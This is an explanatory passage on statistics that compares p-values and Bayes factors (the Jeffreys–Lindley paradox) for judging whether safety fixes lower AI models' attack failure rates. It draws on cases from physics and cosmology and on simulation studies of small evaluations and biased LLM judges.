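For z = 2 the solution is k = 49.4, so the Bayes factor crosses 1 when the prior is about 7.0 standard errors wide. In Lovric's worked example with 50 observations, this happens at a prior width of t = 0.99. Choosing t = 0.8 gives a BF01 of 0.83, which slightly favours an effect, while t = 1.5 gives 1.47, which slightly favours no effect. A heavy-tailed prior that common statistical software uses by default gives almost exactly 1.00.

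Lovric argues that such a reversal is worse than ordinary sensitivity to a prior, because the two analysts disagree about the direction of the evidence, not just its strength. But Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47 are both very weak evidence. The reversal is more serious in his example with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, where BF01 is 0.62 with t = 0.05, 10.4 with t = 1 and 20.7 with t = 2. He describes all of these priors as defensible, although t = 2 would be an odd choice for anyone who expected effects near the observed 0.028 standard deviations.

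The flip point rises quickly with z, from 22.6 standard errors at z = 2.5 to 90 at z = 3. In a test with a few hundred trials, priors that wide would imply that implausibly large effects are typical. Which hypothesis the Bayes factor favors is therefore mainly in doubt for borderline results, at least until the standard error becomes very small.

To apply this to failure rates, we need a measure of change that behaves well when rates are low. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and the odds ratio compares the odds without the fix to the odds with it. Its logarithm, the log odds ratio, is zero when the fix changes nothing. For the original attacks,

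log odds ratio = ln((30 × 183) / (170 × 17)) = 0.64

standard error = √(1/30 + 1/170 + 1/17 + 1/183) = 0.32

Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z of 1.99, slightly below the 2.02 from the difference in rates. *Informed Bayesian Inference for the A/B Test* (2019) describes software that models two proportions this way, with one prior on the log odds ratio and another on the average log odds of the two groups. The calculations below use the simpler formula for an average, with the same estimate and standard error.

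With a prior scale of 0.5, a drop of one prior standard deviation would lower a failure rate of 15% to about 9.7%. With a scale of 1, it would lower the rate to about 6.1%. For the original attacks, these priors give BF10 values of 2.2 and 1.9, which slightly favour a change. At scales above about 2.2, the Bayes factor favours no change.

The larger hypothetical evaluations from the previous section have nearly the same p-value, but their flip points are much lower.

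| Attacks per version | Failures without / with the fix | Scale at the flip point | BF01 with scale 0.5 | BF01 with scale 1 | BF01 with uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 / 17 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 256 / 215 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 20,000 | 2,415 / 2,285 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 16.2 |

With 200 attacks per version, the Bayes factor favours "no change" only if the prior is very wide. With 2,000, it favours "no change" under one of two quite ordinary priors and a change under the other. With 20,000, it favours "no change" under both, and an analyst would conclude otherwise only if they expected small changes from the start.

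The uniform priors favour H0 in every row because they amount to a very wide prior on the log odds ratio, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. This is above the flip point even in the smallest test. A change of one standard deviation would take a failure rate of 15% down to 1.3% or up to 70%, and few people would expect either from a new output filter.

Width explains only part of the difference. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.6 gives a BF01 of only about 1.1 for the original attacks, compared with 1.6 from the uniform priors. Part of the remaining difference comes from a feature of the uniform priors that Dablander and colleagues identified. These priors treat the two rates as unrelated, so the expected difference between the versions is largest when one rate is known to be close to 0 or 100%. Under a prior on the log odds ratio, the expected difference in percentage points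 is instead smaller when rates are extreme.

They demonstrate this with two groups of 100 that have equal results. When half of each group has the property, the uniform priors give a BF01 of 5.7 and the prior on the log odds ratio gives 3.7. When nobody in either group has it, the values are 50.75 and 1.4. The second case corresponds to a safety test in which no attack succeeds against either version. Even 20 unsuccessful attacks per version would give a BF01 of 10.8 under uniform priors. Such a test could not have shown an improvement, because no attack succeeded against the version without the fix, so it seems wrong to count it as strong evidence that the fix does nothing.

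Dablander and colleagues recommend the prior on the log odds ratio, with a scale of 1, as the new default. This looks like good advice for safety tests with low failure rates. In the example with 28 and 14 failures in 2,100 attacks, switching to this prior changes the Bayes factor from 12 to 1 for "no change" to about 2.4 to 1 for a change.

BF10 also depends on whether H1 is one-sided. So far, H1 has treated the fix as equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate. If the team instead uses an H1 in which the fix can only lower the rate, all the prior probability goes to the half of the range where the data fall, and BF10 nearly doubles. For the original attacks, it becomes 3.6 with a scale of 1. Even the uniform priors then give a BF10 of about 1.2, so they no longer favour H0. Whether a one-sided H1 is justified depends on the fix. Extra training can unintentionally make a model less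 safe, and a team that rules this out in advance is assuming part of what it wants to show.

The prior continues to affect Bayes factors as data accumulate, whereas in many Bayesian analyses the data soon outweigh it. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, calls this influence long-lasting. Estimates of the effect barely change with the prior. For the original attacks, the probability that the fix lowers the failure rate, assuming the two rates differ, is 0.95 with a scale of 0.5, 0.97 with a scale of 1 and 0.98 with uniform priors. When Dablander and colleagues reanalysed published medical results, the two kinds of prior also gave very different Bayes factors but similar estimates.

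No calculation can remove the need to choose a scale for the prior. Berger and Sellke suggest reporting the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors and letting readers find the one closest to their own view. For the original attacks, this would show weak evidence for a change under priors of modest width and weak evidence against it under very wide ones. A team reporting a single number should choose the scale before running the test, perhaps from the effects of earlier fixes, because choosing it afterwards would let the team pick which conclusion the Bayes factor supports.

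### Six failures before and none after

Many safety tests produce only a few failures, and the design of such a test can determine whether the Bayes factor favors an effect or no effect. Suppose 6 of 200 attacks succeed without the fix and none of 200 succeed with it.

If the two versions faced separate random samples of attacks, the evaluator can use Fisher's exact test. Given six failures in total, the probability that all of them fall in the group without the fix is 0.0150. The opposite split is equally probable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.030. With uniform priors on the two rates,

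BF01 = (201 × 201 / 401) × 0.0150 = 1.5

The significance test rejects "no improvement" and the Bayes factor slightly favours it, as with the original attacks.

Now suppose the evaluator ran the same 200 attacks on both versions. Six succeeded without the fix and failed with it, none did the reverse, and the other 194 had the same outcome both times. The six attacks whose outcomes differed are called discordant pairs. Under H0, each discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction, so the probability that all six favor the fix is 1/64. The two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

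For the Bayes factor, H1 needs a prior on the probability that a discordant pair favours the fix. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then among N discordant pairs every possible number in favour of the fix, from 0 to N, has the same probability, 1/(N + 1). Under H0, the probability that exactly b of them favour it is C(N, b)/2ᴺ, where C(N, b) is the number of ways to choose b pairs out of N. Dividing gives

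BF01 = (N + 1) × C(N, b) / 2ᴺ

With N = 6 and b = 6 this is 7/64, or 0.11, so the data favour a change by about 9 to 1. The p-value is almost the same as before, but the earlier Bayes factor slightly favoured H0.

To see why, we can break the Bayes factor for separate samples into one part that depends on the total number of failures and another that depends on how they split between the versions. Under H0 with a uniform prior, the probability of a total of six is 1 in 401. Under H1, every pair of counts has a probability of 1 in 40,401, and seven pairs add up to six, so the probability of that total is 7 in 40,401. The low total therefore favours H0 by 14.4 to 1. Given the total, the observed split has a probability of 0.0150 under H0 and 1/7 under H1, which favours a change by 9.5 to 1. Dividing 14.4 by 9.5 gives the BF01 of 1.5.

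The evidence for "no change" thus comes entirely from both versions rarely failing. Under H1, the two failure rates have independent uniform priors, so it is a coincidence if both are low, while under H0 the versions share a single rate. But the two versions are the same model apart from the fix, and we would expect a model that fails 3% of the time to still fail rarely after a small change. The low total is therefore poor evidence that the fix does nothing. The paired calculation leaves out the total and uses only the direction of the changes, which is why its result is so close to the 9.5 from the split.

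The Bayes factor of 1.6 for "no change" on the original attacks can be divided in the same way. The total of 47 failures favours H0 by 2.1 to 1, and the split between 30 and 17 favours a change by 1.3 to 1. So even on these attacks, the Bayes factor favours "no change" because the failure rate is low, not because of the comparison between the versions.

One more result could still sharply lower a BF10 of 9 from six attacks. If a seventh attack had succeeded only against the model with the fix, the p-value would be 0.125 and BF10 would be 2.3. The uniform prior on the direction of change is also generous, since it treats a fix that stops nearly every attack as just as likely as one that stops slightly more than it lets through. If the log odds that a discordant pair favours the fix instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the six pairs give a BF10 of about 4.6.

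Pairing does not remove the paradox either. The paired formula has its own multiplier, which grows with the square root of the number of discordant pairs. At a p-value of 0.05, the Bayes factor with a uniform prior favours a change when there are few discordant pairs, is neutral at about 70 and favours H0 beyond that. Published trials of safety fixes include paired results.

An evaluator who runs the same attacks on both versions should therefore record the outcome of each attack. An evaluator with only the totals of 6 and 0 would be likely to use the calculation for separate samples, which ignores the pairing and, with uniform priors, gives a Bayes factor that favors the opposite hypothesis.

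### What a p-value near 0.05 can support at best

The Bayes factor depends on the prior, but an analyst can calculate how strongly it would favour a change under the most favourable prior allowed. For a test based on z, this limit does not depend on the sample size. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage calculated such limits in 1963 for all possible priors and for bell-shaped priors centred on zero. Berger and Sellke added limits for priors that are symmetric around zero, and for symmetric priors that never rise as effects get larger.

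The limit for all priors comes from the best-fitting effect, as in the previous section:

BF01 ≥ exp(−z²/2)

For bell-shaped priors centred on zero, the best choice is the scale at which the Bayes factor reaches its lowest value, k = z² − 1. Putting this into the formula gives

BF01 ≥ z × exp(−(z² − 1)/2)

A further limit needs only the p-value. Aust and colleagues attribute it to a 2001 paper by Thomas Sellke and co-authors:

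BF01 ≥ −e × p × ln p, for p below 1/e

One way to derive the limit uses the distribution of p-values, which is flat under H0. Small p-values are more common under H1, and a simple family of curves describes this with the density a × p^(a − 1), where a is between 0 and 1. The value of a that best fits the observed p-value is −1/ln p, which gives the limit. This limit covers many reasonable priors but not all of them.

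The table applies these limits to a p-value of 0.05 and to the result for the original attacks, where the difference in rates gives a z of 2.02. The probabilities of H0 assume even prior odds.

| Priors allowed under H1 | Highest BF10 at p = 0.05 | Lowest probability of H0 | Highest BF10 for the 400 attacks | Lowest probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All priors | 6.8 | 0.13 | 7.7 | 0.12 |
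| Symmetric around zero | 3.4 | 0.23 | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Symmetric and never rising away from zero | 2.4 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Bell-shaped, centred on zero | 2.1 | 0.32 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| Limit from −e × p × ln p | 2.5 | 0.29 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

The third and fourth rows are more realistic than the first for someone with no particular effect in mind. In those rows, the strongest possible evidence for a change on the original attacks is between 2 and 3 to 1. The prior with a scale of 0.5 on the log odds ratio gave 2.2, which is close to the maximum for a bell-shaped prior. A reader who starts with even odds should therefore give "no change" a probability of more than a quarter, unless they have grounds for predicting a specific effect or at least its direction.

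According to Berger and Sellke, an analyst with a p-value of 0.05 can bring the probability of H0 down to 5% only by giving H0 a prior probability of just 15% and choosing the symmetric prior that most favours a change. They argue that few readers would accept such an analysis, but that experimenters who reject H0 at the 5% level reach the same confidence without having to state any bias.

They also express the limit as a frequency. In a long series of tests where half the null hypotheses are true, the null is true for at least 22% of the results with a z between 1.96 and 2 in either direction, whatever the size of the real effects in the other half. A team that tests many fixes, half of them useless, can expect at least 22% of its barely significant results to come from useless fixes.

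These limits assume that z follows a bell curve. *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) found that the lower limits on the Bayes factor and on the probability of H0 are also much larger than the p-value in binomial tests. The limits in the table can fail when counts are very small. For six discordant pairs that all favour the fix, the last row's formula would cap BF10 at 3.4, yet the uniform prior gave 9.1. The formula treats the p-value as continuous, but six pairs can produce only a few p-values, and 0.031 is the smallest. The true upper limit on BF10 for these pairs is 64 across all priors, 32 across symmetric priors, and 9.1 across symmetric priors that never rise away from an even chance. Among priors of that last kind, the uniform prior gives the largest BF10.

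Lowering the probability of H0 from 50% to 5% with the best bell-shaped prior requires a z of about 3.0, or a p-value of 0.0025. With 30 failures in 200 attacks without the fix, reaching that threshold would require no more than 11 failures with it, instead of the 17 observed.

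## Cases in other sciences where the two verdicts clashed

Most of the numbers so far came from imagined evaluations, so nobody can check whether the fix worked. For a few real disputes in other sciences, analysts can calculate both a p-value and a Bayes factor, and later work has settled some of these disputes.

### The node of Venus

In the 1890s the American astronomer Simon Newcomb compared the orbits of the inner planets with Newton's theory of gravity. He had 12,319 observations of Venus. The node of Venus's orbit, the point where the planet crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, moves slowly. Newcomb's value for this motion differed from the theoretical value by about 3.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.0005.

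The Bayes factor gives much weaker evidence of a discrepancy. If we count each observation once and use the unit-information prior, BF10 is only about 4. With a prior 25 times as wide, the result would favour no discrepancy, with a BF01 of 6.

The discrepancy was not real. General relativity explained a much larger anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but it predicts no appreciable effect on the node of Venus, and modern orbits fitted to radar and spacecraft data rule out an excess of that size. Chance alone would produce such a deviation about once in 2,000 tests, so a systematic error in the old observations or calculations seems more likely. The significance test was badly wrong. The Bayes factor with the narrower prior was wrong too, but it gave much less reason to believe the discrepancy was real.

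### A hundred million trials of mind over machine

From the late 1970s, a laboratory at Princeton University asked volunteers to influence electronic random event generators by thought alone. If thought has no effect, each trial has a 50% chance of success. In 1990, the astronomer William Jefferys reanalysed 104,490,000 of these trials, of which 52,263,471 were successes. That is 18,471 more than half, or about one extra success per 5,700 trials.

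The excess is 3.61 standard errors, so the p-value is 0.0003. With a uniform prior on the success rate, BF01 is 12 in favour of pure chance. Robert quotes the same Bayes factor from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who used the experiments to illustrate the paradox. (Robert gives the p-value as 0.003, which does not fit the counts and is probably a misprint.)

The uniform prior is far too wide for anyone who had followed this kind of research and expected at most a tiny effect. The table shows the results when H1 allows only a narrower range of equally likely success rates.

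| Success rates allowed under H1 | BF01 | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 12 | 12 to 1 for chance |
| 40 to 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 to 1 for chance |
| 49 to 51% | 0.24 | 4 to 1 for an effect |
| 49.9 to 50.1% | 0.024 | 42 to 1 for an effect |

The Bayes factor switches from favoring an effect to favoring no effect when the range grows wider than about 8 percentage points. So these trials are good evidence against a large psychic effect and, taken at face value, fairly strong evidence for a tiny departure from 50%.

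H1 covers anything that could move the success rate, including a psychic effect, a slightly biased generator or a few recording errors. In the late 1990s, the Princeton group and two German laboratories repeated the experiments and found an effect about ten times smaller, which was not convincingly significant.

Even without a Bayes factor, most scientists would have doubted the original result because they already considered psychic influence extremely improbable. Under the prior most favourable to an effect, the data favour one by 686 to 1. A reader who initially gave psychic influence a one-in-a-million chance would still give it only about one in 1,500. This scepticism comes from the prior odds, and the BF01 of 12 adds little to it.

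### The birth ratio

In a common teaching example of the paradox, the null is false. A city records 98,451 births, 49,581 of them boys, and H0 is that exactly half of all births are boys. The excess of boys is 2.27 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.024. A uniform prior on the share of boys gives a BF01 of about 19, which raises the probability of H0 from 50% to 95%.

Demographers know that H0 is false, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, which makes boys 51.2% of births. On this view, the significance test correctly rejects H0, while the Bayes factor strongly supports it.

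But the counts are almost certainly made up. The example gives no city or period, and only 50.4% of the births are boys. At the usual ratio, we would expect about 50,426 boys in this many births, and the example's 49,581 is more than five standard errors below that. A real city with the usual ratio and this many births would typically produce a z of about 7.7, and the Bayes factor would then be billions to one against an even split, even with the uniform prior.

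The example shows how much harm a carelessly chosen prior can do. If the prior under H1 is instead a bell curve centred on one half with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the same counts favour an unequal ratio by about 1.9 to 1.

### Why particle physicists wait for five standard errors

Particle physicists customarily announce a discovery only when the data deviate from the null hypothesis by at least five standard errors (5σ). They usually count deviations in only one direction, so 5σ corresponds to a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million. Cousins recounts that when two teams at CERN announced the particle now known as the Higgs boson in July 2012, one had reached 5σ and the other had reached 5σ or 4.9σ, depending on which types of decay it combined.

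One reason for this strictness is that physicists often look for a bump in a spectrum without knowing the new particle's mass, so a chance fluctuation at any mass could pass for a discovery. Fowlie (2019), in *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches*, simulated searches modelled on one that contributed to the Higgs discovery. Correcting for the number of possible masses lowered the significance by about 1σ. Converting the posterior probability of "no particle" to the same scale typically gave a figure another 1σ to 2σ lower. A bump that looks like 5σ at its own mass may therefore correspond to only 2σ or 3σ in Bayesian terms.

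Physicists also have unusually good reasons to take a point null seriously. Cousins notes that they often give real credence to the idea that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, holds to a far greater precision than they can measure. The prior under H1 may also extend over effects thousands of times larger than the standard error. The paradox becomes severe under these conditions.

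Under Cousins's formulas, a Bayes factor with a bell-shaped prior favours the null at 3σ if the prior is more than about 90 standard errors wide, at 4σ if it is more than about 3,000, and at 5σ if it is more than about 270,000. Cousins gives examples from particle physics in which the verdicts can conflict at up to 4σ. The 5σ rule makes a reversal much less likely, but its threshold is still a constant multiple of the standard error, which is what Jeffreys objected to. Cousins writes of a "5σ myth" and wants readers to look at confidence intervals as well as the p-value.

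Fowlie also describes a false alarm below that threshold. In 2015 both CERN teams saw hints of a new particle with a mass of 750 GeV, about six times that of the Higgs. One team's data gave a p-value of about 0.02 after correction for the many possible masses. Fowlie's Bayesian analysis, with even prior odds, gave "no particle" a probability of about 0.2. The hints disappeared when the teams collected more data.

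The Bayes factor also favored the wrong hypothesis, by about 4 to 1. But a reader who mistook the p-value of 0.02 for the probability of "no particle" would have been much more confident in the discovery than one who saw the posterior of 0.2. Fowlie cites a general limit showing that if H0 is true and the prior odds are even, a posterior of 0.2 or lower occurs at most 25% of the time. For the Higgs data, both the p-value and the posterior were very close to zero, so the choice of method made no practical difference.

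### Evolving dark energy

Since 2025, cosmologists have had a dispute of this kind over dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. In the standard theory, dark energy's density never changes. A rival theory lets the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density vary, where w0 is the ratio today and wa describes how it changes over time. The standard theory is the special case in which w0 is −1 and wa is 0, which makes it a point null within the rival theory.

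The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies, and its team condenses the map into about a dozen measurements of distance. The team combined those from its second data release with measurements of the cosmic microwave background (CMB), radiation left over from the early universe. A significance test on the combined data rejected constant dark energy at 3.1σ (p = 0.002).

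Ong, Yallup and Handley (2025), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, calculated the Bayes factor for essentially the same data. They used the DESI team's prior, uniform from −3 to 1 for w0 and from −3 to 2 for wa. BF01 was about 1.8 in favour of constant dark energy. The data are about 500 times as probable under the best-fitting version of evolving dark energy as under constant dark energy, but averaging over the whole prior cancels this advantage.

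*The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, calls this a case of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The team also checked whether a faulty p-value could be responsible, using the DESI data alone because the full combination would have taken too much computing. A million simulated datasets with constant dark energy gave a p-value of 0.066, compared with 0.093 from the standard formula. The formula had therefore slightly understated the evidence against the null, while the Bayes factor still favoured the null by about 4 to 1.

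Both measures change when cosmologists add distances to supernovae (exploding stars), and the result depends on which supernova catalogue they use. The odds in the table come from Ong and colleagues' Bayes factors.

| Catalogue added to DESI and CMB data | Significance reported by DESI | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1σ | 0.002 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 0.005 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
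| Union3 | 3.8σ | 0.0002 | 3.9 to 1 for evolving |
| DES-SN5YR | 4.2σ | 0.00003 | 28 to 1 for evolving |

The clearest conflict is in the second row. The two methods agree in the last row, but they stopped agreeing after astronomers recalibrated the DES-SN5YR catalogue. With the new version, Ong and colleagues found odds of 1.3 to 1 for constant dark energy. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recalibration and a reanalysis with more CMB data also lowered the significance from 4.2σ to about 3.2σ. Neither method had protected against a calibration problem in the data.

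Camilleri and colleagues published both a significance level and a Bayes factor for a combined catalogue of 2,884 supernovae. With the DESI and CMB data added, they reject constant dark energy at 3.1σ or 3.3σ, depending on how they choose the best fit, but their Bayes factor favours evolving dark energy by only about 1.6 to 1. Their prior caps w0 at −0.4 instead of 1, and with the wider range the Bayes factor would be close to 1.

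A more drastic change of prior reverses the result. In *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026) replaced uniform priors with one that gives more weight to parameter values where the predictions change most sharply. Harold Jeffreys proposed this prior too, in 1946. For the original DES-SN5YR combination, the Bayes factor changed from about 38 to 1 for evolving dark energy to about 250 to 1 against it, while the estimates of w0 and wa barely changed.

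This does not make 250 to 1 the better answer, because the new prior puts much of its weight on extreme versions of the rival theory. Those versions would have drastically altered the expansion of the universe, and they fit the data badly. Layton and colleagues present the prior as a test of robustness and say their result does not rule out evolving dark energy.

The comparison also depends on the limits chosen for a uniform prior. Patel, Chakraborty and Amendola (2024), in *The prior dependence of the DESI results*, showed for the first data release that reducing the lower limit shifts the comparison towards constant dark energy. For the strongest combination in the second release, however, *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) reports that both prior ranges would have to be more than ten times as wide to remove the preference for evolving dark energy, which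 most cosmologists would consider unreasonable. The preference in the last row of the table was therefore fairly robust to the width of a uniform prior, but the recalibration still removed it.

*An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) points out that each data release repeats the same test, so the significance quoted from a p-value no longer has its usual error rate. With two tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection can reach 10%.

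Nobody yet knows which theory is right. The Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, released its final results in November 2026. They do not quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Ong and colleagues think the evidence is overstated.

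### How far the cases can settle which verdict to trust

In the three real cases with a fairly clear outcome (Venus, the random event generators and the 750 GeV bump), the null was probably true, or any effect was far smaller than first reported. The Bayes factor favoured the null only with very wide priors, which few experts would have chosen. With reasonably narrow priors, it favoured an effect in all three. Its advantage in these cases was that it indicated weaker evidence for an effect than the p-value seemed to.

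The three cases are also a small, non-random sample. Writers on the paradox look for examples in which a tiny p-value supports something their readers already doubt, such as psychic powers. The opposite mistake, where a Bayes factor wrongly supports "no effect", is harder to notice because researchers tend to stop studying the question after such a result. The standard example of this mistake, the birth ratio, uses invented counts.

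Even a complete list of such conflicts would partly reflect how often null hypotheses are true in those fields. If nine out of ten null hypotheses in a field are true, an analyst who always concludes "no effect" will be right nine times out of ten without looking at any data. That success rate would not apply to safety fixes, because developers design them to change a model's behaviour.

The cases are still a practical warning for evaluators who use large samples. Systematic error, rather than bad luck, probably misled analysts of the Venus observations and the DES-SN5YR catalogue, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. In the hypothetical evaluation with 20,000 attacks per version, the significant difference was 0.65 percentage points. Even if the fix were useless, an automated grader could produce that difference by wrongly clearing about one response in 150 from the model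 with the fix and none from the other version. Neither the p-value nor the Bayes factor would reveal the error. Before choosing between the two verdicts on a difference that small, the evaluator should have people check a sample of the grader's decisions on both versions.

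## Simulation studies of error rates in small AI evaluations

The p-value and the Bayes factor for the original 400 attacks both assume that the attacks are independent, that the scores are correct and that the results did not influence when the team stopped testing. Simulations can measure how often a method gets the failure rates wrong, because whoever writes the simulation sets the true rates.

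### Intervals for 3 to 100 items

Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. In each experiment they drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets per rate at each size, or 80,000 in all. They then measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

The simulations compared several kinds of interval. The normal approximation takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The bootstrap redraws the data at random 10,000 times and uses the spread of the results. The Wilson interval keeps every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and takes the middle 95% of the posterior.

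| Setting | Coverage of the normal approximation | Methods that did better |
|---|---|---|
| One model, independent items | Too low; 92.5% with 100 items | Wilson, Bayesian |
| One model, related items in clusters | Too low in small samples, even with a correction for clusters | Bayesian model of the clusters |
| Two models, separate items | Far too low in small samples | Bayesian; Fisher's exact test covers too often |
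| Two models, same items | Far too low in small samples | Bayesian |

Bootstrap intervals also contained the true value too rarely. The normal approximation does worst when failures are very rare. If none of 20 attacks succeeds, its standard error is zero, so the interval includes only a failure rate of zero. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both extend up to 16%.

The main experiments favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the analysis used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals for a single model were too wide in small samples, though the problem shrank as the number of items grew. When they simulated two models with exactly equal rates on the same items, the Bayesian and normal intervals had very similar coverage. The normal approximation may therefore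 be acceptable for testing "no improvement" but still give a poor interval for the size of a real improvement.

For comparing models, they recommend Bayesian intervals and the probability that one model is better. That probability was 98% for the original attacks. If a team deploys a fix whenever the probability exceeds 97.5%, it will deploy about 2.5% of useless fixes, about the same as with a two-sided z-test at the 5% level.

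A Bayes factor for a point null also has error rates. Its false-positive rate is the p-value at which it favours neither hypothesis, and with uniform priors this rate falls as trials accumulate. For a given number of trials, a lower false-positive rate means more missed effects. With 200 attacks per version and a fix that cuts failures from 15% to 8.5%, the Bayes factor favours "no change" about 59% of the time, while the z-test misses the effect about half the time.

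### Significance tests with fewer than 100 items

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated a wider range of small evaluations, including some with success rates of 2% or 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark as the truth.

In simulated evaluations with pass-or-fail outcomes on the same items, the standard tests rejected a true null less often than the 5% target. McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs, rejected it in 0.3% of evaluations with 20 items and 1.8% of those with 100. The mid-p version, which counts the observed result at half its probability, came closer to the target, at 0.9% and 3.2%. For the six discordant pairs that all favoured the fix, it would lower the p-value from 0.031 to 0.016.

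Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that the bootstrap is unreliable for small paired comparisons. Nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. But Arawjo prefers a different replacement, the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one artificial discordant pair in each direction before applying the normal approximation. Its coverage was at least 91.7% in every simulated scenario, compared with a minimum of 89.0% for the Bayesian method from Bowyer and colleagues. The gap is small, and either method is much better than the bootstrap. For the six attacks out of 200, the Bonett–Price interval runs from 0.3 to 5.7 percentage points in favour of the fix.

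With correctly scored, independent items, then, a textbook test raises few false alarms even in a small evaluation.

### When the judge treats the two versions differently

Many evaluators use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's responses. Suppose 12% of attacks succeed both with and without the fix, so the fix does nothing. The judge never flags a safe response, and without the fix it catches 95% of the real failures. The fix makes the model open every answer with a warning, which lowers the judge's detection rate to 80%. The measured failure rates are therefore 11.4% without the fix and 9.6% with it.

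The table gives typical results, using the z-test and the Bayes factor with uniform priors.

| Attacks per version | Measured failures without / with the fix | z | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 23 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 11 to 1 for no change |
| 2,000 | 228 / 192 | 1.86 | 0.063 | 7 to 1 for no change |
| 20,000 | 2,280 / 1,920 | 5.87 | 0.000000004 | over 200,000 to 1 for a change |

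The false improvement typically becomes significant at about 2,200 attacks per version. The Bayes factor starts to favour a change only at about 4,800, and its support for a change then grows without limit as attacks are added. Both methods detect a difference given enough data because the measured rates do differ.

An equal error rate in both versions is less dangerous, because it would shrink the measured improvement from a real fix but not create a false one. If the judge caught 80% of failures with and without the fix, and the true failure rate were 12% in both versions, both measured rates would be 9.6%. If the fix cut failures from 15% to 8.5%, the measured rate would fall from 12% to 6.8%.

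Bias can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo constructed an example in which a new prompt raised the quality of written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it, and the judge favored longer feedback. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points. Collecting more such scores would strengthen a Bayes factor for "no change", even though the prompt improves the feedback.

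### Why close agreement with people is not enough

Researchers usually check a judge by having people score some of the same responses. If the two sets of scores agree closely, the researchers run their tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo found that on five-point scales this practice was most likely to produce false positives when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99.

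Random error in a judge's scores lowers their agreement with human scores, but it also hides bias. In a test with 200 responses per version, a judge might add 0.3 standard deviations to the scores of one version only. If the judge's random errors are twice as large as the real variation between responses, its scores have a correlation of 0.45 with human scores and the false-positive rate is about 27%. If the errors are half as large as the real variation, the correlation rises to 0.89 and the false-positive rate to about 77%. On measures that penalise a constant shift, a judge can approach perfect agreement only if its bias is small, so the false-positive rate eventually falls as agreement rises.

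The peak does not apply to pass-or-fail scores, which most safety tests use. For these, Arawjo found that a higher Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, meant fewer false positives. But when the judge had a strong bias, the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

Arawjo also gives an example with real essays by students learning English. Six AI judges from different companies scored 860 essays on four topics, and a test on their average scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002). The judges had a kappa of 0.66 with human raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic. But trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges overrated the essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

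### Correcting the judge with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of judge scores. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. The judge scores every response.
2. People label a random sample of responses from each version.
3. The analyst calculates how far the judge's failure rate is from the human one in each sample, and adds that difference to the judge's rate for the remaining responses.
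4. The analyst widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the correction.

Suppose people label 500 of the 20,000 responses from each version in the example above. In a typical sample, they find 60 failures for each version, while the judge flags 57 without the fix and 48 with it. The correction therefore adds 0.6 points to the judge's failure rate without the fix and 2.4 points to its rate with the fix, which makes both 12%. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 1.6 points either side of zero. It would extend 4.0 points either side with the human labels alone. With the uncorrected judge, it would extend only 0.6 points either side, but it would be centered on an incorrect difference of 1.8 points.

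More refined versions give the judge's scores less weight when they track the human labels poorly. Arawjo applied one of these versions to nine common tests, using more than 2,000 simulated scenarios per test with no real effect. The average false-positive rate was between 4.4% and 5.3% with the correction and between 15% and 17% without it. In a harsher check on real judge scores, where each group had a different judge, the false-positive rate was between 4% and 6% for the corrected tests and between 57% and 97% for the uncorrected ones.

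The sample of items that people label has to be random. When Arawjo simulated people choosing items based on the items themselves, one corrected test had a false-positive rate of 59% in its worst scenario. The team must also keep the labels it uses for the correction separate from those it used to tune the judge.

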